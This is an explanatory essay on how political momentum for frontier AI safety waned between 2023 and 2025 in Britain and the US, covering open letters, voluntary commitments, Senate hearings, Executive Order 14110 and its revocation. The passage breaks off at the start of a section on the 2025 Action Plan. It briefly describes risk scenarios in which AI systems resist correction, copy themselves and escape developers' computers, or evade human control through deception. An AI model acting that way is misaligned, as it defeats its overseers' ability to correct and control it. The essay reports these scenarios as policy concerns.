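# The loss of political momentum on frontier AI safety after 2023

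## What was the political case for frontier AI safety in 2023?

Frontier AI safety is the effort to keep the most capable general-purpose AI models from causing a catastrophe. Until 2023 it was mainly the concern of researchers, philosophers and a few companies. That year the British and US governments took it up. The British prime minister warned in a speech that humanity might lose control of AI, and the White House collected safety promises from the companies building it. By early 2025 both governments spoke mainly of growth, innovation and competition with China.

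*Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a UK Government discussion paper, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. British officials worked from this definition, under which the models that count as frontier change as AI advances. In 2023 they were mainly large language models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. These models learn to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text. AlphaFold, a powerful tool for biology research, fell outside the definition because its range of tasks is narrow.

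In this debate, a catastrophic risk is a chance of mass death or of a lasting loss of human control. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe two routes to such an outcome. People might cause it, by accident or by using AI to make something such as a biological weapon. Or an AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended and resist their attempts to correct it.

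Neither worry was new in 2023, but ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made the regulatory problem harder to put off. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, recounts that British governments had held for years that the state should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. That approach works fairly well for a program with one job, because the regulator that already oversees the job can oversee the program. But a general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and any dangerous abilities it has are present before anyone has chosen a use for it. This raised the question of whether governments should also oversee how companies build such models. In a white paper of March 2023, when ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, British ministers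 answered that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" and that rules might stifle innovation.

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, offered a politically attractive answer (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It proposed rules for the few models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The most capable models need vast and fast-growing amounts of computing power, which only a handful of developers can afford. Ritchie and colleagues explain that a government could therefore concentrate on those developers and leave the rest of the industry alone (Markus Anderljung is an author of both works).

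In 2023, political leaders gave frontier AI safety a great deal of attention and Britain set up one substantial new institution, but governments placed very little obligation on developers. Political momentum can mean any of these three. *Attention* is what leaders say, *institutions* are the bodies they fund and staff, and *obligations* are what developers must do or face a penalty. Leaders can drop a theme from one speech to the next. A public body has a budget and employees, so it tends to outlast the speech that founded it, though a later minister can give it other work. An obligation holds even if no one still talks about the reason for it.

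### Attention: the two open letters

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. Its longer-term demands included dedicated regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

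The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff stressed that the pause would not affect systems already on the market or AI research in general. More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it a week after its release, and more than 31,000 eventually did. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who would soon work for the UK government.

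No government imposed a moratorium, but the letter did prompt political discussion. Ritchie and colleagues note that the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it in the House of Commons and argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records a discussion of risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Two months earlier, Sunak's ministers had given growth much higher priority than such concerns.

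The second letter, a single sentence long, appeared six days after that meeting. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, and the three chief executives who had just met Sunak: Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The signatories also included Ted Lieu, a sitting US congressman, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

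Unlike the pause letter, which would have set a laboratory's work back six months, the extinction statement proposed no policy and required nothing further of its signatories. This partly explains why both executives and their critics signed it. Its organisers wrote in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that they wanted to "open up discussion" and that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. By that measure they succeeded, as Sunak read the statement aloud in a speech five months later.

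### Institutions: the British taskforce

In April, Sunak's government had already announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce ("foundation model" is another name for a large general-purpose model). The first aim was to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in the technology and to spread its use, with safety as an accompanying theme. In June, Ritchie and colleagues write, the government turned the taskforce towards safety and made Hogarth its chair.

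The taskforce's terms were unusual for a small public body. According to the UK Government press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, had the kind of delegated authority given to the Covid vaccine taskforce, and agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. AI companies promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

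Hogarth's first progress report shows how little expertise in frontier AI the British state had. The department that housed the taskforce employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, but in June only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than fifty years of such experience combined, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which took that name on the day of the report. Bengio joined its advisory board, as did the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. One partner, the nonprofit ARC Evals, had already tested for OpenAI and Anthropic whether their models could copy themselves and operate on their own.

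In late October, a week before his international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI Safety Institute. Britain's AI safety institutions were growing quickly, but the taskforce saw models because companies had agreed to show them, and it had no power to hold back a release.

### Obligations: the White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, the US government under Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The commitment most relevant to catastrophic risk was to red-team major new models, which means deliberately trying to make them do harm. The companies, working with outside experts, would test whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons, hack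 computer systems or replicate themselves. They would also share information about dangers with one another and with governments, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Other promises covered rewards for people who report flaws, marking AI-made audio and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on bias and privacy, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

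Promises that referred to particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released, so on the day of the announcement they covered nothing that a customer could use. Eight more companies joined in September, under revised wording that covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The administration acknowledged that the commitments were not law. The text describes them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same matters. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest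 at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

These figures measure disclosure, which can differ from conduct. A company may protect its weights well and have good reason to keep the details private, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. But the commitments had no monitoring or penalties, so an outsider cannot tell a company that quietly kept its word from one that did nothing. Wang and colleagues consider this the main flaw in the design, which seems right.

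Binding rules were scarce elsewhere too. The Senate held hearings, but Congress passed no statute on frontier models, and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. The main exception was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of models beyond the existing frontier to report their training runs and safety tests to the government.

### The argument that ministers accepted

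In his speech of 26 October, Sunak made the case more fully than any other head of government, and his officials published the evidence for it in an accompanying discussion paper.

The case started from how quickly AI was improving. Over a decade, developers had increased the computing power used to train leading systems by a factor of 55 million. GPT-3.5 did worse than most people on calculus questions, but GPT-4, released months later, did about as well as the median person. Developers could forecast average performance fairly well as models grew, but not which new abilities would appear, and they often discovered these only after release.

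The case also rested on how little anyone understood the models. Engineers specify what ordinary software will do, but AI developers specify a learning process, which produces hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. The paper described frontier systems as "black boxes" even to the people who make them, and safety testing as ad hoc, without established standards.

The last step concerned incentives. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people other than its developer, as with pollution, and a company that slowed down to test might fall behind one that did not. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) concluded that the state had to do some of the testing itself, because "we should not rely on [developers] marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess threats to national security.

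Sunak hedged the extreme scenarios, calling loss of control the most unlikely of the risks and telling the public not to lose sleep over it. The discussion paper acknowledged that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match human abilities within twenty years. The case rested on the size of the possible harm and on warnings from the developers themselves. Sunak also made an economic argument, telling the audience that leadership in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment. Even at the height of official concern, the prime minister was presenting safety as a means to growth.

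Sunak concluded from all this that Britain should not "rush to regulate", since nobody can write sensible laws for something not yet understood. That conclusion does not obviously follow. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Sunak too bleak about the state of knowledge and pointed to years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its risks. A simpler objection is that the law can require companies to let an independent body test a model before release without anyone understanding the model first. If anything, ignorance is a reason to require such tests. After the summit, Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, called for binding requirements on the companies.

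### The charge of distraction

Other critics thought that ministers were worrying about the wrong thing. In June 2023 *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday distracted from the harm AI was already doing, encouraged nations to race for the technology and let a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion of rules. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru doubted the motives of people who invested heavily in AI companies while warning that AI might end the world. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted the effort to go into the known problems of misinformation, biased data and outputs, and the loss of privacy. Some critics also objected that regulating only frontier models would concentrate power in a few hands.

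One claim is that concern about extinction crowds out concern for everything else. The other is about whose interests the alarm served.

Swoboda and colleagues reply to both. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) They find no evidence that talk of extinction drove the surge of investment in AI, and think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They argue that attention is not a fixed quantity, and that interest in present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do little against a system that escapes control.

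The 2023 documents mostly support them on attention. The White House commitments cover bias, privacy and the protection of children alongside biological weapons, and the British discussion paper discusses disinformation, jobs and discrimination before loss of control.

The reply is less convincing on interests. Swoboda and colleagues say that executives are prominent in AI policy because they already had wealth and power. That may well be true, but it concedes the critics' point that they are prominent. Three executives discussed "voluntary actions" with the prime minister in May, and voluntary promises were most of what their companies had given by the end of the year. That does not show that they raised the alarm to get light rules. Many of the people raising it had no such stake, and the pause letter's signatories had asked for regulators, liability and, if necessary, a government moratorium.

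## How did the US Congress move from safety hearings to an innovation agenda?

Only Congress could have turned the companies' promises to the White House into lasting law, and for some months in 2023 it looked willing. Senators of both parties discussed a federal agency to license the most powerful models, and the head of OpenAI told them he would welcome one, but no such law passed. By May 2024 the senators leading on AI were asking mainly for research money, and a year later the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on how to win a race with China. Congress dropped licensing well before the November 2024 election, though support for the weaker approach of voluntary standards and government testing lasted until after it.

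### The hearings of 2023

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the first in a planned series of hearings on rules for AI. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read by a clone of his voice. He and several colleagues said Congress should act early on AI because it had waited too long on social media and children had suffered for it.

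The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that the three witnesses wanted different kinds of regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs before any wide release, and an agency with the power to recall products. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licensing and testing for models above a capability threshold.

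Altman gave the details when the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. A new agency would license the most capable systems and could revoke the licences. It would set tests that a model had to pass before release, for example on whether the model could copy itself and escape its developer's computers. Independent experts would audit the results. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared this to the licensing of nuclear power plants and asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business. Altman said it clearly should. But he told another senator that he intended the scheme for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and not for the models of 2023. He thought that getting to that point might take a long time.

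Richard Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He also doubted that Congress was up to the job, since the founders had designed the Senate to slow things down.

Catastrophic risk was a fairly small part of the hearing. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not yet named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that someone might use AI to kill everybody, but more of the questions concerned elections, copyright, privacy and local newspapers. Senators who wanted a regulator had many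 reasons, so their support does not show that they all agreed with the case Sunak made that autumn.

The subcommittee came closer to that case on 25 July, when it heard Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described his research as an attempt to find out how people can forever keep power over entities that will become more powerful than they are. It was the Judiciary Committee's fifth hearing on AI that year, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) reported "bipartisan unanimity" on the need to regulate. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised the senators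 for a substantive discussion of existential risk. The Center campaigned for regulation and picked quotations that suited it, and the hearing also dealt with privacy, misinformation and jobs. Still, the Senate had never given three such witnesses a panel to themselves on this subject before ChatGPT.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In September Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, published an outline for a law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the outline's five parts: a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harm, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

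The licensing rule would have covered "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)", as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. This went further than Altman's proposal to license only models that came after GPT-4, which was already on the market.

A developer would have had to register with the oversight body, which could have audited any company that applied for a licence. People harmed by an AI system could have sued the company behind it. Crowell & Moring explain that the two senators also wanted to make clear that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, does not apply to AI. The government would have used export controls and sanctions to keep advanced AI from hostile countries, according to Akin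 Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). Rivalry with other states was therefore already part of the strictest proposal of 2023.

Blumenthal called the outline the first tough and comprehensive blueprint for enforceable protections, and Inside Privacy (2023) reported that he hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of the year. None came, and a year later AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the outline as proposed. Part of the difficulty was practical. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat who agreed that regulating AI's uses was not enough, had told Altman in May that she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. The September outline named GPT-4 as an example but did not settle which later models would be covered.

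### Nine closed forums

Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, was running a separate series of nine private "AI Insight Forums" for invited experts between September and December 2023. He organized them with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests, while the senators reported more than 150 in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024).

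Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the first forum, along with trade unionists, civil rights leaders and a few researchers. Later sessions covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses such as health care and lending, elections, privacy, liability, copyright, transparency and national security.

One of the nine forums dealt with catastrophe. Schumer introduced it on 6 December as a session on long-term risks and "preventing doomsday scenarios", with an hour for the risks and an hour for solutions (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). Its 17 participants included Bengio, Russell, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could end humanity. They also included Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist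 and investor who doubts such scenarios, and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm opposed to most regulation of AI models. Attendees told reporters there was a clear divide, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. The senators' summary records that participants differed widely on how worried to be and agreed mostly on the need for more research.

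Guests at other sessions agreed much more easily. That afternoon the national security forum, with executives from Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, agreed that the United States had to stay ahead of its adversaries. In October, every attendee at the innovation forum had endorsed the same schedule of federal research spending, rising from $8 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2026. Because the four senators had set out to find areas of consensus, their plan was bound to focus on funding and competition and include little about catastrophic risk, whatever they privately believed.

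By the end of the year their ambitions were shrinking. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported that Schumer said comprehensive bipartisan legislation would be "exceedingly ambitious", and that Rounds spoke of "five or six" bills without naming any. Two weeks later, Axios (2023) concluded that how Congress would handle AI was hardly clearer than it had been six months earlier.

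### The Senate roadmap

The four senators published their plan, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024, almost exactly a year after Altman's testimony. Its most specific request, which Congress never funded, was for federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. A national security commission had proposed that figure in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The American Institute of Physics noted that the senators wanted to use "emergency" appropriations to reach it, much as Congress had done for semiconductors in 2022.

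The Hill called the plan "light on calls for specific regulations". One of its eight policy chapters is about guarding against AI risks, and it consists of a short introduction and six recommendations. The senators encouraged companies to test their models and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They asked committees to support testing methods and to consider rules based on what a model can do, which was also the principle behind Altman's threshold. They also asked for "an analytical framework" to specify when the law should require tests before release.

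This last request is the closest the roadmap comes to the 2023 proposals, but it is a considerable retreat from them. Blumenthal and Hawley had specified which models needed a licence and who would issue it. Eight months later, Schumer's group asked committees to work out when a compulsory test might be justified, and its roadmap included no licensing agency. On liability, Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted a right to sue, while the group asked committees to consider whether the existing standards needed additions.

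The chapter on national security also covers catastrophic risk. The senators asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and then prepare a policy. They warned that AI could increase the threat from biological weapons. They also wanted a way to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons data. Classification is a more drastic idea than a licence, which suggests that some of the alarm of 2023 remained, expressed as concern about national security. The funding list includes the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models, but gives no amount for it.

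The group left nearly everything else to the committees. It had always presented its work as a complement to theirs, since no single committee covers all of AI, and Roll Call (2024) described the result as a vision of laws for committees to consider. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer still spoke of an effort to "enhance but also regulate" AI. The group hoped for action that year, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), though an election was less than six months away.

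### The House report and the stalled bills

The House of Representatives came to a similar position more slowly. In February 2024 its Republican speaker and Democratic minority leader created a 24-member task force. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it with Ted Lieu, the Democrat who had signed the statement on extinction the year before. The task force's December 2024 report contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The members advised Congress to legislate in small steps and to rely on the agencies that already oversee each industry. They did not propose licensing or a spending target like the Senate's $32 billion.

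The House report has no chapter on catastrophic risk, but discusses it under national security and in connection with open models, whose weights anyone can download. The task force saw little evidence so far for restricting these models, and wanted the government to keep monitoring for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Lieu signed that statement and still put his name to the report's cautious, sector-by-sector programme, so a congressman's signature on the statement was weak evidence of the policies he would support.

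A few members of Congress did write proposals on frontier safety in these two years. None became law.

| Proposal | What it would have done | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (Markey, Budd; July 2023) | Made health officials assess whether AI could help people create biological threats | No vote of the full Senate |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (September 2023) | Licences, audits and a right to sue | Never became a bill |
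| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (Thune, Klobuchar; November 2023) | Standards from NIST, with duties for the riskiest uses | Passed the Senate Commerce Committee; no floor vote |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Cantwell, Young; April 2024) | Given the US AISI a basis in law | Passed the Senate Commerce Committee; no floor vote |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (Obernolte; September 2024) | Created a similar testing centre by statute | Passed the House Science Committee; no floor vote |
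| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (Romney and others; December 2024) | Federal review of the most powerful models | Expired with that Congress in January 2025 |

The last of these dealt most directly with catastrophe. In April 2024 the Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King proposed federal oversight of "extreme" risks, by which they meant AI that could help someone mount a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. The plan would have applied only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing power. Schumer's group published its roadmap a month later without adopting it. The bill that followed in December would have set up a safety review office in the Commerce Department. By then even this, the strictest safety bill, had American dominance in its title. Romney was about to retire, and the Congress had about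 two weeks left.

The bills that got furthest were more modest. They would have funded research, supported standards and written the US AISI into law, and they had sponsors from both parties. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee in 2024, later said that seven bills had passed the committee that year and then "got stuck in the lame duck", the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. She appeared to blame Ted Cruz of Texas, then the committee's senior Republican, for not being ready to negotiate. This is one side's account, but it fits what Cruz said after he became chair.

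### The race hearing of May 2025

On 8 May 2025 Cruz convened the Senate Commerce Committee for a hearing called *Winning the AI Race*. According to the committee's notice, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the purpose was to examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed innovation and secure American dominance. The witnesses were Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

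In his opening statement at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz opposed much more than licensing. He said America had to beat China and should regulate AI as lightly as it had the early internet. He attacked testing regimes and official guidance on best practice as "something out of Orwell", and rejected even "supposedly benign" regulation that might hold back innovation. The two parties had been working together on these modest testing and guidance measures the summer before.

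Altman's position had changed too. When Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed European system of prior approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and an executive can dislike European law and still favour an American licence. Yet in 2023 Altman had asked for a form of prior approval himself, with tests that a model must pass before release and an agency to enforce them. His written statement in 2025 did not propose an agency, a licence or a compulsory audit. It had one short paragraph on safety, about OpenAI's own testing and transparency, and far more on data centres, energy and the company's $500 billion Stargate building project.

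The reversal is stranger given Altman's view of the technology. In 2023 the approach of AGI was the reason for a licence. By 2025 he was confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, so by that forecast the danger the licence was meant to address was much closer. Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it", and added that it could be helpful.

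Altman kept some of his old position. He told the committee that there would of course be rules and that the technology needed "some guardrails", and he wrote in his statement that AGI will not reach its full potential unless it is safe. The patriotic theme was not new either, since he had also called American leadership "critical" in 2023. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, nevertheless saw a notable shift in posture among the industry's leaders. One guess, in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood of the moment. That seems plausible, and it would also apply to his 2023 testimony, when the mood in the room favoured regulation.

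Comparing the two hearings exaggerates how much Congress changed, because committee chairs choose both the subject and the witnesses. One was a Judiciary hearing on oversight under a Democratic chair, and the other was a Commerce hearing on competitiveness under a Republican. Fortune (2025) made a similar allowance for Altman, noting that the 2025 session was all about geopolitical stakes. But by then both parties commonly used the language of competition. Cantwell, arguing for the standards that Cruz disliked, told the committee that she was "all for winning" and that standards would help the country move faster.

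Cruz attributed the shift to the 2024 election. In Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he called AI a "sleeper issue" in that election because Democrats favored the European model and voters chose Republicans. His explanation doesn't fit licensing, which Schumer's group left out of its roadmap six months before the election, when Democrats ran the Senate, and which no committee had put into a bill. It fits standards and the US AISI better, since bipartisan bills on these were still advancing in the summer of 2024 and stopped after the Republican victory. Even then, Cruz's colleagues did not support him on state regulation. He had promised the hearing a bill that would, among other things, prevent "needless state overregulation", but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a measure against state AI laws from a budget bill.

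## What did the Trump administration repeal, and what did it keep?

Because Congress had passed no law, the one federal duty on frontier developers rested on an order by President Biden, which the next president could cancel. Donald Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he made American "dominance" in AI official policy, and in July his White House published a plan to achieve it. Under the plan, the administration would cut regulation, but agencies would also test frontier models for dangerous abilities, fund research into how the models work and tighten the checks on people who order synthetic DNA. Biden's order had already set agencies to work on much of this safety work.

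### How Executive Order 14110 worked

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, four days after Sunak's speech. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only if an existing law gives the president that power. The White House relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start using the Act to require reports from developers of the most powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters.

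The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines the models in question, "dual-use foundation models", as having at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and working across a wide range of contexts. They also perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The official US definition therefore covered both routes to catastrophe, misuse and loss of control.

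A developer cannot apply that definition before training, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. So the order had an interim test based on computing power. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners had to report any cluster in a single data centre, with very fast internal connections, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The Commerce Department could change these thresholds. They were a crude way to decide which models a rule would cover, a question Blumenthal and Hawley had left open, but a company could easily calculate whether they applied to it.

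A hypothetical company plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. That gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the order's threshold for models. On a cluster exactly at the order's threshold for clusters, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, the training would take 3 million seconds, or about five weeks.

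Before training, the company would have had to tell the government about the planned run and its physical and digital protections against sophisticated attackers. If it owned the cluster, it would also have had to report the location and total computing power. Once the model existed, it would have had to report who owned and held the weights, how it guarded them, and the results of its red-team tests. Those included tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop, found and exploited software flaws, influenced real or virtual events, or could copy itself. The company would also have had to describe what it had done about any problems.

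The reporting rules set no pass mark for tests and did not let officials delay a release. If tests showed that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, the company would have had to report this, but could then have released the model anyway. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report only the relevant tests it had chosen to run, so a careless developer would have had less to disclose than a careful one.

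The rest of the order's safety chapter mostly gave jobs to agencies:

- NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming and on managing the risks of generative AI.
- The Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats.
- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how AI might help people make such weapons, and to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the training and release of risky models.
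- The White House science office was to set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Agencies that pay for biological research would then make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed it.

Much of the order had nothing to do with catastrophe. It also covered discrimination, workers' rights, privacy, consumer protection and visas for skilled immigrants.

### What the revocation ended

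Trump revoked the order without giving any reason that concerned AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that were revoked together. The stated purpose was to undo policies on diversity, immigration and climate.

After the revocation, the Commerce Department was no longer under orders to collect reports from developers. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described the start of reporting about a year earlier. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final version when Biden left office. Trump's officials would have needed a formal process to repeal a final regulation. The government published none of the reports, so outsiders cannot tell how much it learned from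 them. Recurring tasks also lapsed, such as the yearly assessments of the risks of AI in critical infrastructure.

Work that agencies had already finished remained. NIST had published guidance on generative AI, the science office had issued the framework for DNA screening, Biden had signed a memorandum on AI and national security, and the Commerce Department had reported on open-weight models. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the Commerce report found many benefits in such models and too little evidence to permanently rule restrictions in or out. Trump put all of Biden's security memoranda under review and told two White House councils to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled orders.

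The legal powers behind the order also remained in place. The Defense Production Act was still available to any president who wanted developers to report again. Biden had relied on a second power, a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks declared in 2015, to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. In March 2025 Trump told the Speaker of the House that this emergency "remains in effect".

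### The order of 23 January 2025

Trump's replacement, Executive Order 14179, is far shorter. Its one-sentence policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). The word "safe" occurs once, in the title of the order that Trump had just revoked. The only fault in AI systems that the new order mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

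The order required three advisers to identify any actions taken under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and grant exemptions until they did. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI, and it replaced them in April. The same advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

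The order left officials to decide which parts of Biden's safety work to keep, based on whether each part was an obstacle to dominance. It did not itself close any institution or forbid any kind of testing. Officials decided that frontier testing was not an obstacle.

### The AI Action Plan

The plan, *Winning the Race*, appeared on 23 July 2025. It proposed more than 90 actions, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025). In the introduction, the White House compares AI to the space race, calls Biden's measures "dangerous" and quotes Vice President Vance's attack on "onerous regulation" at the Paris summit in February 2025.

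Under the deregulatory proposals in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (full text in AGORA, 2025), officials would ask businesses which federal rules hindered AI and then revise or repeal those rules. They would review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and past settlements for anything that "unduly" burdened AI, and would consider a state's AI laws when deciding how much AI-related funding to give it. NIST would remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The government would buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias", and it would encourage open-weight models.

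Frontier safety comes up in several later chapters:

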